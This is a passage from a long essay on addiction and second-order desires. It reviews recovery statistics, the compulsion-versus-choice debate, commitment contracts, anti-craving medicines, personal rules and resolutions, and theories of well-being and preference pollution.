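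A few addicts may nevertheless find it much harder to recover than the rest. If every cocaine addict had a 16 per cent chance of recovering each year, only about 1 per cent would still be addicted after 25 years. People typically become dependent at about 20, so they would then be in their mid-40s, but Heyman reported that 5 per cent were still addicted in their 40s. According to *Addiction Between Choice and Compulsion* (Holton and Berridge, 2014), Heyman argues that most people who stay addicted do so because they have other psychiatric illnesses.

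Most people recovered in other surveys too. *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy* cites two sets of American surveys in which 77 and 86 per cent of people who said they had once been addicted reported no problems in the past year. It also cites an official estimate that 40 to 60 per cent of patients relapse after treatment.

Smokers do worse, and we know more about what they want. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that 67.7 per cent of adult smokers in 2022 wanted to quit. About 53 per cent had tried in the past year, but only 8.8 per cent had recently quit for at least six months, or roughly one for every six who tried. So in any one year, most smokers with a meta-preference against smoking fail to act on it for long.

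Heroin users in a study by Yih-Ing Hser and colleagues did worse still. The study followed 581 men whom California had sent to compulsory treatment in the early 1960s. After 33 years, 284 of them were dead. About a fifth of those interviewed tested positive for heroin, and others were in prison or refused the test. The courts had ordered the men's treatment, so not all of them wanted to quit. But at least some of those who used heroin until they died had probably wanted to be free of it.

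### Why clinics and surveys disagree

People who don't recover from addiction are overrepresented in clinics. Suppose that 100 people in a town become addicted each year, and that 90 recover after two years while 10 stay addicted for thirty. On any given day, the town has 180 people with short addictions and 300 with long ones. A doctor who sees a fair sample will find that most are chronic cases, although nine addicts in ten recover quickly. In practice her sample won't be fair, because people with worse problems are more likely to seek help. In the survey Heyman used, only 16 per cent of currently addicted people were in any treatment. He added that the older studies drew on prison hospitals, where many patients had long arrest records, little education and no spouse. People with these characteristics are less likely to quit.

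Household surveys have the opposite problem: they can make recovery look more common than it is. Suppose that of 100 people who were once addicted, 50 have recovered, 30 are still addicted and 20 have died of the addiction. A survey of the living will find that 50 out of 80, or 63 per cent, have recovered, when the true figure is 50 per cent. It may also miss people who are homeless, in prison or unwilling to talk. Heyman thought it unlikely that enough addicts were missing or dead to change the trends much. The bias is greatest when a survey looks only for successes. *The UK National Recovery Survey* (Day, Manitsa and colleagues, 2024) found that 102 of 2,061 people had overcome a drug or alcohol problem. This is useful for studying how people recover, but not for estimating how many tried and failed.

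Some people who seem to have recovered may never have been addicted. *Addiction as a brain disease revised*, a 2021 defence of the disease view, points out that interviewers don't always give the same person the same diagnosis twice. If one interview finds that a person has been dependent at some point in their life, and another five years later finds that they never have, one of the interviews was wrong. If a survey counts 60 recoveries among 100 current or former addicts, and 30 of the 60 were never addicted, the true recovery rate is 30 out of 70, or 43 per cent.

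Stricter criteria have a similar effect. *How Many People have Alcohol Use Disorders?* reanalyses an American survey in which 24.9 per cent of people had met the standard criteria for an alcohol disorder at some time and 9.9 per cent had met them in the past year. On those figures, 60 per cent of those who had ever had a disorder had recovered. Under criteria meant to pick out only genuine disorders, the two figures fell to 6.8 and 4.3 per cent, and the recovery rate to 37 per cent. The analysis was done after the fact, but it suggests that surveys with loose criteria make addiction look easier to escape than it is.

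To find out how often meta-preferences fail for life, researchers would have to identify people who want to be rid of a craving, then follow both their wishes and their drug use until they die. But the population surveys also include people who didn't want to stop until the day they did, and the death records include people who never wanted to stop. Lifelong failure almost certainly happens, given how many smokers want to quit and how few do in a year, but nobody knows how common it is.

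### Compulsion or choice?

Researchers still disagree about what kind of failure addiction is. In 1997 Alan Leshner, then the director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, argued that it is a brain disease, partly to reduce stigma. Supporters of this view usually add that addicts take drugs compulsively. Heyman replied that people quit for the sort of reasons that affect other decisions, such as money, the law and their children's respect. He thinks addicts choose what is best from a narrow, short-term perspective and end up worse off overall, so he didn't conclude that they are rational.

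The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that neither disease nor choice explains every case. In an interview for Overthink's *Addiction with Hanna Pickard*, she said that drug use in addiction is voluntary, meaning flexible and goal-directed, because addicts tend to take meaningful alternatives when they have them. She began to doubt the disease view while working in a clinic where patients signed a contract to stop using and carried it with them. The contract helped many patients, though not all, and she thought that a piece of paper could not cure a brain disease. Her inference seems too quick, since a reminder might help someone whose self-control is impaired, as a handrail helps someone with a weak leg.

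Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, asks why people go on using drugs when it is plainly bad for them. One answer is that being an addict can be part of who they are. In an informal study she describes, the psychologist Robert West asked smokers in their first week of quitting whether they were smokers or ex-smokers. Half said ex-smokers, and half of those were still abstinent six months later. Everyone who had said smokers was smoking again. People who were more likely to succeed may also have been readier to call themselves ex-smokers, but Pickard reports that larger studies support the link between seeing oneself as an ex-smoker and staying abstinent.

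An addict's identity can also keep him from having a meta-preference against his desire for the drug. In the interview, Pickard quoted a man called Jake, who had cared more about cocaine than about his loved ones for fifteen years and didn't know who to be without it. She thinks he is right about what he values but that, for his own sake, he should value something else. If Jake uses cocaine until he dies, his life will look from the outside like the unwilling addict's, although he may never have clearly wanted to lose the desire.

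Pickard had argued that addictive desires can't be irresistible. Finding a dealer takes planning, so it is an action rather than a reflex, and she held that people act only when they could also refrain. Di Nucci, in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Agency*, replied with the example of an addict who can drive to her dealer through town or by the ring road. She could refrain from driving through town, so by Pickard's standard she acts when she drives that way, even if she couldn't have stayed at home. The example shows that an addict could have a choice of route but no choice about the drug, though Di Nucci did not claim that real addicts are in this position.

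*Addiction: Choice or Compulsion?* defends the middle view that behaviour can be compulsive without being irresistible. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often carry out their rituals deliberately and can learn to delay them. In one kind of therapy, a patient who fears contamination pats a dog and then waits, longer each time, before washing. If she couldn't resist at all, the therapy could not begin. So addicts may respond to incentives and still be compulsive. On this view, addiction greatly increases the effort needed to choose something other than the drug. Robinson and Berridge hold a similar position. They accept that addiction is not compulsive in Aristotle's sense, in which a wind carries a person off and he contributes nothing, but they call it a "motivational compulsion".

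A chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy and Science of Addiction* objects that a softer meaning of compulsion explains less. If an addict can resist with effort, and resisting would save her job and her marriage, we still need to know why she doesn't make the effort. The middle view can explain this if the effort is small on each occasion but the occasions never stop.

A related dispute is about one leading theory, that drug use becomes compulsive when habits take over from the pursuit of goals. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024) argued in *Does compulsion explain addiction?* that this idea comes mainly from animal experiments and doesn't fit what clinicians see in people. Ersche (2024) replied in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* that they had stressed the differences between addicted patients and those with obsessive-compulsive disorder and ignored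 what the two groups share. Hogarth (2024), in *Motivated reasoning and scientific racism in compulsion theory of human addiction*, accused the theory's supporters of under-reporting contrary results. He also thought they blamed drug use for poor test performance without properly checking for the effects of poverty and other disadvantages. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2025) continued the argument in *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change*.

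### "Could not" and "did not"

Pickard told Winsby that on the usual account, a person has the power to do otherwise if her behaviour responds to incentives. Researchers can test this by varying the incentive, which makes it a better test than the gun. In 1999, Kenneth Silverman and colleagues tested methadone patients who had kept using cocaine even when offered up to $1,155 in vouchers to stop. Each patient went through three nine-week periods, one with no vouchers, one with up to $382 and one with up to $3,480. Of the 22 who completed all three, 45 per cent abstained for at least four weeks when the most money was on offer. In the other periods, only one patient abstained for more than two weeks.

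Nearly half of these patients were able to stop for at least a month, although the failure of the earlier treatment might have suggested that they couldn't. The others may have been unable to stop, or they might have stopped for $10,000. A patient's failure to respond doesn't show which is true, and researchers can't keep raising the payment indefinitely to find out.

The answer also depends on how long a person has to resist. If a smoker refuses 99 cigarettes in 100 and has 20 chances to smoke a day, her chance of refusing all 600 in a month is 0.99^600, or about 1 in 400. If she refused 999 in 1,000, it would be about 55 per cent. A researcher who offered her money to refuse a single cigarette would find that she could, but would probably see her smoke within a month. Sceptics tend to ask whether an addict could refuse a single cigarette, but an addict who says she can't quit usually means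 for the rest of her life.

Even a month of this would not tell us whether her meta-preference could win, because an incentive adds a new reason to stop. A better experiment would start with people who say in a cool state that they want to be rid of their craving and would welcome being stopped. Researchers could then measure the smallest reward that keeps each person abstinent for a month, and ask them during cravings what they think they should do. A smoker who needs only a few dollars probably has a meta-preference that nearly wins on its own. If another smoker fails however large the reward, and says even as she lights up that she would rather have the money, it would be hard to argue that she was simply doing what she preferred.

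## What can a person do when the meta-preference cannot win directly?

A smoker who gives in whenever she has a craving can still act against it at another time, such as breakfast. By the strength condition, she makes a change only if M + G is greater than S + c. If she can't strengthen her wish to be rid of the craving, she can try to alter the other terms or choose when to make the decision.

The easiest strategy is to choose when to act. In the earlier example, the smoking she would give up was worth 4 to her when she was calm and 10 during a craving, so before a craving comes she should book, buy and take whatever might help her. While calm, she can also precommit, which means removing or penalising an option she expects to want later.

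If she removes the option, say by emptying the house of cigarettes and staying in, it no longer matters how highly she values smoking at ten o'clock. But she still has the craving, so she gains G without M. At breakfast G is 4, which equals S and leaves nothing to offset c. With these numbers she would take the pill but would not empty the house, unless she also valued not being moved by the craving or expected the craving to fade with disuse.

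A penalty lowers S, because a cigarette is worth less to her if smoking it brings a forfeit. Penalties are well suited to single cigarettes. The cigarette in her hand was worth 0.5, and skipping it gained her only 0.01, so any forfeit above 0.49 would make her refuse it. A medicine that weakens the craving also lowers S, and it gives her part of M.

### Paying to lose an option

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, modelled a person who chooses a menu in the morning and an option from that menu later. In their example, a woman prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning but craves a hamburger at lunchtime. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or go somewhere that serves both and try to resist. The value to her of a menu A is

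U(A) = max(u + v) − max v,

where each maximum is over the options on the menu. Here u is how she values an option when she can commit to it in advance, and v is how tempting it is. When the time comes, she chooses the option with the highest u + v, which is a compromise between the two. If a more tempting option was available, the difference in v is the cost of her self-control.

Suppose that for a drinker, abstaining has a u of 10 and a v of 0, while drinking has a u of 4 and a v of 8.

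| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstaining only | 10 | 0 | 10 | Abstains |
| Both | 12 | 8 | 4 | Drinks |
| Drinking only | 12 | 8 | 4 | Drinks |

In the morning, she would give up as much as 6 to remove an option that she would choose in the evening. Becker and Murphy's rational addict would never do this. The drinker may also give something up to avoid a temptation that she would resist. If drinking had a v of only 5, its total would be 9 and she would abstain, but the menu with both options would be worth 10 − 5 = 5. She would then give up as much as 5 to avoid having to resist.

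Weakening the urge slightly may not help. In this example, if a medicine lowers the v of drinking from 8 to 7, she still drinks, and the menu is still worth 4. She starts to gain only when v falls below 6. After that, each one-unit drop in v raises the menu's value by one unit, until at 0 she is as well off as if she had no drink in the house.

A penalty can leave her worse off even if it stops her from drinking. Suppose she must pay a fine of 3 for drinking, which lowers u but leaves the drink as tempting as before. Drinking now has a total of 1 + 8 = 9, so she abstains, but she has to resist the full temptation all evening. The menu is worth 10 − 8 = 2, less than when she drank without a fine. The fine helps her only if it also makes the drink less tempting. If it lowers u to 1 and v to 5, the menu is worth 5. A person of this kind should therefore prefer having no drink in the house to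 facing a fine, and should accept a fine only if she expects the thought of it to dampen her craving.

Gul and Pesendorfer derived their formula from four axioms. The distinctive one, Set Betweenness, requires that if a person likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. They acknowledged that the axiom could fail if temptations add up. For example, walking past six bars in an evening might be worse than walking past any one of them.

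They also considered a limiting case, in which self-control is so hard that the person always takes the most tempting option. She still judges the result by u, so she can prefer a menu without the drug. This is close to Frankfurt's unwilling addict. A medicine would help her only if it made the drug no more tempting than abstaining, because she would still take the drug if it ranked even slightly higher in v.

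An earlier paper by the economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin, "An Economic Theory of Self-Control" (1981), divides a person into a planner and a series of doers who each care only about the present. The planner cares about the whole of life and tries to restrain the doers by limiting their options or changing their incentives. Gul and Pesendorfer instead give their drinker a single, unchanging ranking of menus, so they can say without qualification that removing the drink makes her better off. If her evening self were a separate party with different preferences, removing the drink would help one self and harm the other.

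### Deposits, sobriety pay and phone limits

People sometimes pay to restrict themselves. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a contract for smokers with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Bank staff approached 2,000 smokers in the street and offered a random subset an account where they could deposit what they would normally spend on cigarettes. The account paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months, after which the account holders took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and those who failed forfeited it to charity.

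Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11 per cent) signed it. They eventually staked an average of about 550 pesos ($11), roughly the price of six months' cigarettes. A year after the offer, the bank gave everyone it could find a surprise test with no deposits at stake. Smokers offered the contract were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which about 9 to 15 per cent passed. The ranges depend on how one counts the people the bank couldn't test. But 66 per cent of those who signed failed to quit.

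The bank gave another group cards with pictures of diseased lungs and other harms of smoking. Nearly everyone accepted a card, but Giné and colleagues found little evidence that the cards helped anyone quit.

It is less clear that the contract itself caused people to quit. In the largest of three rounds of recruitment, 24 per cent of the signers who took the final test passed, compared with 18 per cent of those who had declined the contract and 14 per cent of the control group. Nine in ten of those offered the contract had declined it, so most of the difference between those offered it and the control group came from people who never risked any money. Giné and colleagues suggested that hearing about the contract might have prompted some of them to try to quit, though chance may also explain part of the difference. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*,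 a summary by a research centre on poverty, adds that many clients had regular visits from a deposit collector, and that nobody knows how much the visits contributed.

Demand for commitment was much higher in Schilbach's (2019) *Alcohol and Self-Control*, a study of 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, who drank every day or nearly every day. For three weeks they visited an office each evening and took a breath test. One group received 90 rupees a visit, drunk or sober. A second received 60 rupees if they had been drinking and 120 if they were sober. A third tried the second scheme for three days and then chose each week between keeping it and receiving a flat sum.

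About half of this third group kept the sobriety scheme when the flat sum was 120 rupees, although the scheme could never pay them more than that. About a third kept it when the flat sum was 150. Those men gave up 30 rupees on each day they came sober and 90 on each day they didn't, when they earned about 300 rupees a day from work. They can't have wanted the scheme for the money, so they probably wanted a reason to stay sober. Some may have wanted to please the researchers, but Schilbach pointed out that the choice was expensive and that the men kept making it after they had seen what it cost.

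The men were also less likely to choose the scheme if they had been drinking when they made the choice. We would expect this if people commit themselves in the cool state, but it could also mean that the scheme appealed most to men who found it easy to come sober.

Sobriety pay raised the share of men who came to the office sober by about 13 percentage points, but it hardly changed how much they drank in total. They reported about one drink fewer before the visit but only about 0.3 fewer over the whole day, which could be due to chance. Most of the men who responded to the pay had put off drinking until after the test. The pay therefore helped men who wanted to stay sober through the working day, but did almost nothing for men who wanted to be rid of their taste for alcohol.

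Men on sobriety pay also saved over 50 per cent more at the office than men who received similar sums unconditionally. Schilbach gave some of the men an account they could not withdraw from until the study ended, which raised savings only among those without sobriety pay. He concluded that drinking makes people more short-sighted about money, so curbing one urge can replace a commitment against another.

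Phone use is a milder habit, but researchers can measure it more accurately. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, asked about 2,000 American adults to install an app that recorded their use of social media, web browsers and YouTube. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. Over twelve weeks, this group used the recorded apps for 22 minutes a day less than the others, or 16 per cent. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78 per cent set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept them to the end. On average, they would have given up $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

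Another part of the experiment bears on whether refusing an urge weakens it. Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use. While the payments lasted, they used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the other participants. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes in the three weeks after that. If cigarettes work the same way, a smoker who refuses for three weeks benefits from skipping those cigarettes and also brings herself a little closer to M. But the effect was fading, and an hour less of Instagram is much less to give up than nicotine.

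### Why so few people sign, and how they get out of it

Most trials of commitment have found less demand than the phone study did. In Schilbach's survey of earlier work, 14 per cent of smokers at an American pharmacy chain and 12 per cent of members of a gym took up a commitment. Demand also tends to fall sharply when people have to pay. In one experiment on tedious work, 59 per cent of students chose to restrict their later options when this was free, but only 9 per cent did so when it cost 25 cents.

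Some smokers decline the contract because they don't want to quit yet. In the Philippine trial, over 70 per cent of those offered it wanted to stop at some time in their lives, but only 18 per cent wanted to stop now. Even among that 18 per cent, fewer than one in five signed.

Others underestimate their future cravings, as Loewenstein thought people do in a cool state. A smoker who expects to have no trouble refusing sees no point in a contract. One who expects to fail has reason to decline because she would probably lose her stake. If two thirds of those who sign will fail, and she thinks she is typical, her expected loss on a $12 stake is $8. If she thinks the contract would raise her chance of quitting from 10 to 33 per cent, it is still worth signing as long as quitting is worth more than about $35 to her. But she may doubt that it would raise her chance at all, in which case she would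 expect to end up still smoking and $12 poorer.

So the people who sign tend to be those who know they have a problem but don't think it hopeless. The Chennai drivers may have been in this position. The average driver had been drinking for more than ten years, long enough to know he had a problem, and he had tried the sobriety scheme for several days before he had to choose. Men who had spent weeks on the scheme were more likely to choose it than men who had never tried it.

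High uptake also needs careful interpretation. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later summary of the phone study, reports that 89 per cent of the people offered the limits used them, but adds that the surveys had guided participants through setting limits to match the use they called ideal. The feature alone would probably have had a smaller effect. Other researchers have found that people may accept a commitment to please an experimenter or because the choice confuses them. Allcott and colleagues replied that their participants had kept their limits for twelve weeks, which is hard to explain by politeness or confusion.

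A commitment also has to hold during the craving it is meant to defeat. The smoker who told her husband not to buy cigarettes can go to the shop herself. During a craving, she will undo an arrangement if a cigarette is then worth more to her than the trouble of undoing it, and she may find ways to make undoing it easier. The drivers could drink after ten at night without breaking the terms of their sobriety pay. The Philippine smokers could stop making deposits. Those who eventually failed made seven deposits on average, while those who passed made twenty-one, so many of those who failed had little money at stake by the time they gave up.

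Allcott and colleagues' app dealt with this partly by making people wait. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, so a person who wanted ten more minutes of videos could not get them by raising the limit. Most participants could ask for extra time once they reached the limit, but many of them had to wait two to twenty minutes for it. With such a delay, a person must either give in before the urge peaks or sit through part of it. The app also let people abandon the limits for good, and only about 4 per cent did, though addicts might do so more often.

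There is still reason to leave a way out of a commitment, because a person may correctly predict tonight's craving but fail to foresee that she will need the locked-up money for a doctor. Schilbach let his participants leave the study and withdraw all their savings on any day, on ethical grounds.

### Medicines that change the desire

Doctors can prescribe several drugs that weaken a craving or spoil the reward, though no pill yet removes a craving for good. Varenicline, a medicine for smokers, partly stimulates the same brain receptors as nicotine. This lowers S by easing craving and withdrawal and by making a cigarette less rewarding. Varenicline makes quitting considerably more likely than a placebo does, although most people who take it still relapse.

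Naltrexone blocks the receptors that heroin acts on, so a dose of heroin has little effect. It also dulls some of the pleasure of alcohol, and some drinkers crave alcohol less while taking it. If Robinson and Berridge are right that people can "want" a drug without liking it, a medicine that takes away only the liking may leave much of the urge in place. Naltrexone comes as a daily tablet or a monthly injection. Someone who takes the tablet has to choose it again every day, including on days when she would rather drink, but she would have to choose the injection only once a month.

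Disulfiram deters drinking by keeping the body from fully breaking down alcohol, so anyone who drinks while taking it soon becomes flushed and sick. The drinker may still want a drink as much as ever, in which case she gets none of M, and a craving she dares not satisfy may be worse than one she can. In Gul and Pesendorfer's terms, disulfiram is a fine, and it leaves her better off only if the prospect of vomiting makes the drink less tempting as well as less wise. She can also escape the fine by not taking the tablets, although she must then wait, perhaps for as long as two weeks, before she can drink safely. Some patients therefore ask a spouse or a nurse to watch them swallow each dose.

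The newest candidates are GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone and treat diabetes and obesity. They drew attention by accident, when patients taking them began to report that they had lost interest in drinking. Some of these patients had presumably never wanted to lose it, so a first-order preference can evidently change without a meta-preference if something acts on the body directly.

Trials of these drugs for drinking have had mixed results. *Searching for New Pharmacological Treatments of Alcohol Use Disorder (AUD)* describes the first, which tested weekly injections of exenatide for 26 weeks in 127 patients who wanted treatment for their drinking. Only 58 completed the trial. *Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists and Alcohol Use Outcomes*, a systematic review, reports that exenatide did not significantly reduce heavy drinking days in the group as a whole. It also reports a secondary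 analysis of a trial on quitting smoking, in which people taking a related drug, dulaglutide, were drinking about 29 per cent less after twelve weeks than people taking a placebo.

The 2025 trial reported in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* measured craving and drinking separately in 48 people who had alcohol use disorder but were not seeking treatment. Those who took semaglutide craved alcohol less from week to week than those who took a placebo, and they had fewer drinks on the days when they drank. The number of heavy drinking days also fell more over time in the semaglutide group. But they drank on about as many days as the placebo group, and their average consumption per calendar day was not significantly lower. Among participants who smoked, those on semaglutide also cut down more on cigarettes. Few people dropped out, and at least 21 of the 24 people on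 semaglutide supplied drinking data every week.

So a weaker craving seems to have affected how much these people drank once they started more than whether they started. That may achieve most of G for a drinker who wants to avoid hangovers and quarrels, but it would not be enough for one who wants never to drink again. These people had not come for treatment, though, so many may not have wanted to stop, and the drug might do more for someone who does. With only 24 people in each group, the trial could also have missed a modest effect on the number of drinking days.

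An editorial, *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*, reports that later trials of semaglutide have found reductions in heavy drinking and alcohol-related harm, but not consistently on every measure. It also discusses how the drugs might work. They may act on the brain's response to reward, or people may drink less because they are losing weight or feel ill from the drug. If nausea explains much of the effect, semaglutide has more in common with disulfiram than with a pill that removes the desire to drink. Larger trials should help to settle this. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* lists one finished trial of oral semaglutide, with 135 participants, whose main outcomes include craving and consumption.

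### Personal rules and resolutions

Some people manage to refuse a cigarette without a contract, medicine or someone to hide the pack. George Ainslie, whose work on discounting explains why a smoker changes her mind as a cigarette gets closer, thought she could use the same discounting to her advantage by adopting a personal rule. Instead of deciding whether to smoke tonight, she decides whether to smoke on all nights like this one.

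Suppose she goes to a party every Friday. A cigarette there is worth 50 to her immediately, and abstaining is worth 100 three days later. She discounts hyperbolically, with a k of 0.5 per day. The table gives the values as they appear to her at the first party, with a cigarette in reach.

| Party | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 50.0 | 40.0 |
| In one week | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| In two weeks | 6.3 | 10.5 |
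| In three weeks | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| All four | 71.7 | 74.9 |

She smokes if she considers tonight alone but abstains if she considers all four parties together, even though she is just as impatient. The later parties are far enough away that she values the larger rewards of abstaining at them more than the pleasure of smoking. This depends on the shape of her discount curve. Someone who discounted by a fixed proportion each day would prefer the same option at every party, so adding the parties together would not change the choice.

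The best plan in the table is to smoke tonight and abstain on the other three occasions, which is worth 50 + 16.7 + 10.5 + 7.7 = 84.9. Ainslie argues that she should still take the four choices together, because she can't count on carrying out that plan. She will face the same choice next Friday, with the same temptation to make an exception, and she can predict what she will do only from her own record. If she smokes tonight, she has reason to expect that she will smoke next time, and then she has less to gain by holding out. Her choice tonight therefore affects the later ones through her confidence in the rule.

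This explains why "never" is easier to keep than "not too many": a smoker can't fool herself about whether she has broken it. It also explains why excuses such as a wedding or a bereavement are dangerous. They make tonight look unlike other nights, so she can smoke without losing faith in herself. Ainslie also thought that rules have drawbacks. A person who relies entirely on an unbroken record may give up completely after one lapse, and a person who treats every meal or purchase as a test case may become rigid and joyless.

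The philosopher Richard Holton gave a different account in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), where he described a resolution as an intention formed to withstand the contrary desires a person expects to have. A smoker who has resolved to quit needs to avoid reopening the question, but she doesn't need a bigger reward to outweigh the cigarette. Holton thought that temptation often changes what people judge best, so a smoker who reconsiders at ten in the evening will probably conclude that one cigarette would do no harm. She can remind herself that she has resolved not to smoke, and even why, as long as she doesn't start deciding again.

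Ainslie's smoker resists a craving by calculating, so she should think about all the Fridays to come. Holton's smoker resists by declining to calculate, and may be safer talking to someone about football. Holton's account fits better with cravings that distort a person's judgement or narrow her attention, because she can't rely on herself to calculate honestly then. Neither method helps much against a cue that makes her light a cigarette without thinking.

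### Is it rational to keep a resolution she no longer prefers to keep?

If the smoker really does prefer a cigarette at ten o'clock, she must act against her preference to keep a resolution not to smoke. Many decision theorists would call that irrational. Johanna Thoma's *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) illustrates the problem with a person on a coffee break. Before the break starts, she would most like to watch one episode of a television series, then none, and least of all two, because she would not finish her work. After one episode, she prefers a second to stopping. If she foresees this and expects to act on it, she will watch nothing. Yet at every moment she prefers one episode to none, so she seems to lose out by always doing what she prefers.

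David Gauthier argued that we should judge ways of deliberating rather than single acts. A woman who keeps her resolutions gets to watch one episode, which even her later preference ranks above the empty break she would otherwise have. So he thought she has reason to keep the resolution when the temptation comes. Thoma replies that after the first episode she judges ways of deliberating by her new preference, and the best one by that standard lets her watch two.

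Gauthier also pointed out that the tempted person may still want to resist on future afternoons. That gives her a reason to adopt a policy of resisting, but she would now prefer a policy with a single exception for today (the 84.9 in the smoker's table). Ainslie could say that this exception would destroy her confidence in the policy, but then she would be resisting because she prefers the consequences, and there would be no conflict with preference to explain.

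Edward McClennen compared the woman before and after the first episode to two people who do better by cooperating. Both prefer one episode to none, and a resolution gets them one. Thoma doubts the comparison. If the two are separate agents, the later one never agreed to the bargain and owes nothing for a favour she didn't ask for. If they are one person who has changed her mind, her old preference has lapsed, and nobody benefits when she honours it.

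These replies assume that a person's preferences at the time determine what it is rational for her to do. Thoma suggests dropping that assumption. A preference may be a poor summary of what a person cares about underneath, and temptation may make it poorer. If the smoker cares as much about her health at ten o'clock as she did at breakfast, and the craving has only distorted her preference, then she should refuse the cigarette because refusing serves what she cares about now. She doesn't need a special argument for keeping resolutions, and no such argument succeeds if what she cares about has really changed.

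Thoma allows for a case in between, where what a person cares about may not settle how she should rank her options, so her preferences before and after the first episode are both acceptable. She then has a reason to stick to one set of preferences, because switching between them could leave her with the empty coffee break, which she would not choose under either.

On this view, a resolution has no authority merely because it came first. Thoma cites the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who resolves to give birth without an epidural, then asks for one during labour. Her resolution was calm and well informed, but her request may better reflect what she cares about. A smoker who breaks a resolution to quit could say the same of her cigarette, and she would sometimes be right. Her case is weaker if, while smoking, she still wishes she weren't acting on the craving. She then hasn't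 changed her mind since making the resolution, and keeping it would be something she still wants.

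## Which preference should others serve, the urge or the meta-preference?

A woman has told her husband not to buy her cigarettes, and on Friday evening she begs him for a packet. Whatever he does, he acts against something she wants. A government that taxes cigarettes faces the same conflict in people it doesn't know, and a company choosing what appears on her phone usually knows only what she has clicked. Which preference they should serve depends partly on what would be good for her and partly on whether it is their place to decide.

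### What would be good for an unwilling addict?

Many philosophers think that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. The unwilling addict is an awkward case for this view, because he both wants the drug and wants to be free of it.

Peter Railton proposed consulting a better-informed version of the person. In "Moral Realism" (1986), he described Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and longs for a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it, and milk would make him feel worse. If he knew everything about his condition and reasoned without error, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for him. The informed Lonnie chooses for someone in the real Lonnie's position, which matters in cases of addiction. An informed adviser with no craving would not want methadone for himself, but he might want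 a heroin addict to want it, because stopping abruptly could be worse.

David Lewis, in "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), held that to value something is to desire to desire it. His example is a thoughtful addict who desires a euphoric daze but hates having that desire. The addict would like to desire ordinary consciousness, so he values it. Lewis added that something is a value only if people would be disposed to value it once they had imagined it as fully as they could. Under this condition, an addict who has thought of sobriety only as an end to his troubles might also have to imagine the long, dull afternoons.

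Railton and Lewis would both usually side with the unwilling addict's meta-preference, but neither has to side with Larry's wish not to be attracted to men. Larry might lose that wish if he knew more, or if he vividly imagined a happy life with Ted. Helping him is difficult because there is no informed Larry to ask.

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) bases welfare on people's actual desires, first-order and second-order alike, but counts only desires that involve genuine attraction. A person with such a desire finds its object appealing and tends to think of it with pleasure. Heathwood distinguishes this from desire in the behavioural sense, in which a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get, and the strength of her desire depends on what she would choose.

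Heathwood describes a smoker who resolves to quit and spends a miserable month resisting almost constant cravings, then dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm. At every moment of that month he does what he most wants, in the behavioural sense, yet he would have been better off smoking. Heathwood explains this by saying that not smoking held little appeal for him that month, while cigarettes appealed to him a great deal.

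The same distinction applies to Parfit's imagined addict, who wakes each morning with a strong desire for an injection that gives him no pleasure. If the injection has no appeal for him, he gains nothing by satisfying the desire, however strong it is. An addict who "wants" a drug without liking it, as Robinson and Berridge describe, may be in a similar position. But an unwilling addict who still loves the drug gets some benefit from taking it. His wish to be free also counts only if freedom attracts him, and a smoker who wants to quit because she thinks she ought to may feel no such attraction. On Heathwood's view, a friend who wants to do what is best for an addict therefore has to find out how much each prospect appeals to him, now and later, which she can't infer from whether a desire is first-order or second-order.

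### Markets and the preferences they create

Economists usually judge a market by how well it satisfies the preferences people have. The economist David George argued that we should also ask whether people want the preferences a market gives them. He raised the question in "Does the Market Create Preferred Preferences?" (1993) and developed his answer in the book *Preference Pollution* (2001).

George compared unwelcome desires to pollution. A factory that dirties a river harms people downstream without having to pay them. Similarly, a seller who gives someone a desire she would rather not have earns money from it and owes her nothing. Suppose that an advertisement would give a woman a taste for cigarettes and earn the seller $2 a week. She would pay $3 a week not to have that taste. If the seller needed her permission, he would have to offer her more than $3, so he would leave her alone.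 Because he doesn't need it, he runs the advertisement, and together they are $1 a week worse off. Yet she buys every packet voluntarily, and each purchase satisfies her preference at the time.

Companies also sell help with acquiring preferences people want or losing ones they don't, such as music lessons, gyms and clinics for smokers. This is compatible with George's argument, but the woman who pays a clinic is paying to undo a change she never agreed to.

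Some meta-preferences are bad guides. Larry desires Ted but would rather not, and a bookshop that makes gay life look attractive might strengthen that desire. Judged by Larry's meta-preference, the shop has polluted his preferences, although the change may be good for him. George's test therefore seems more reliable when it uses the meta-preferences people would keep if they were better informed.

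### Is there a rational person underneath?

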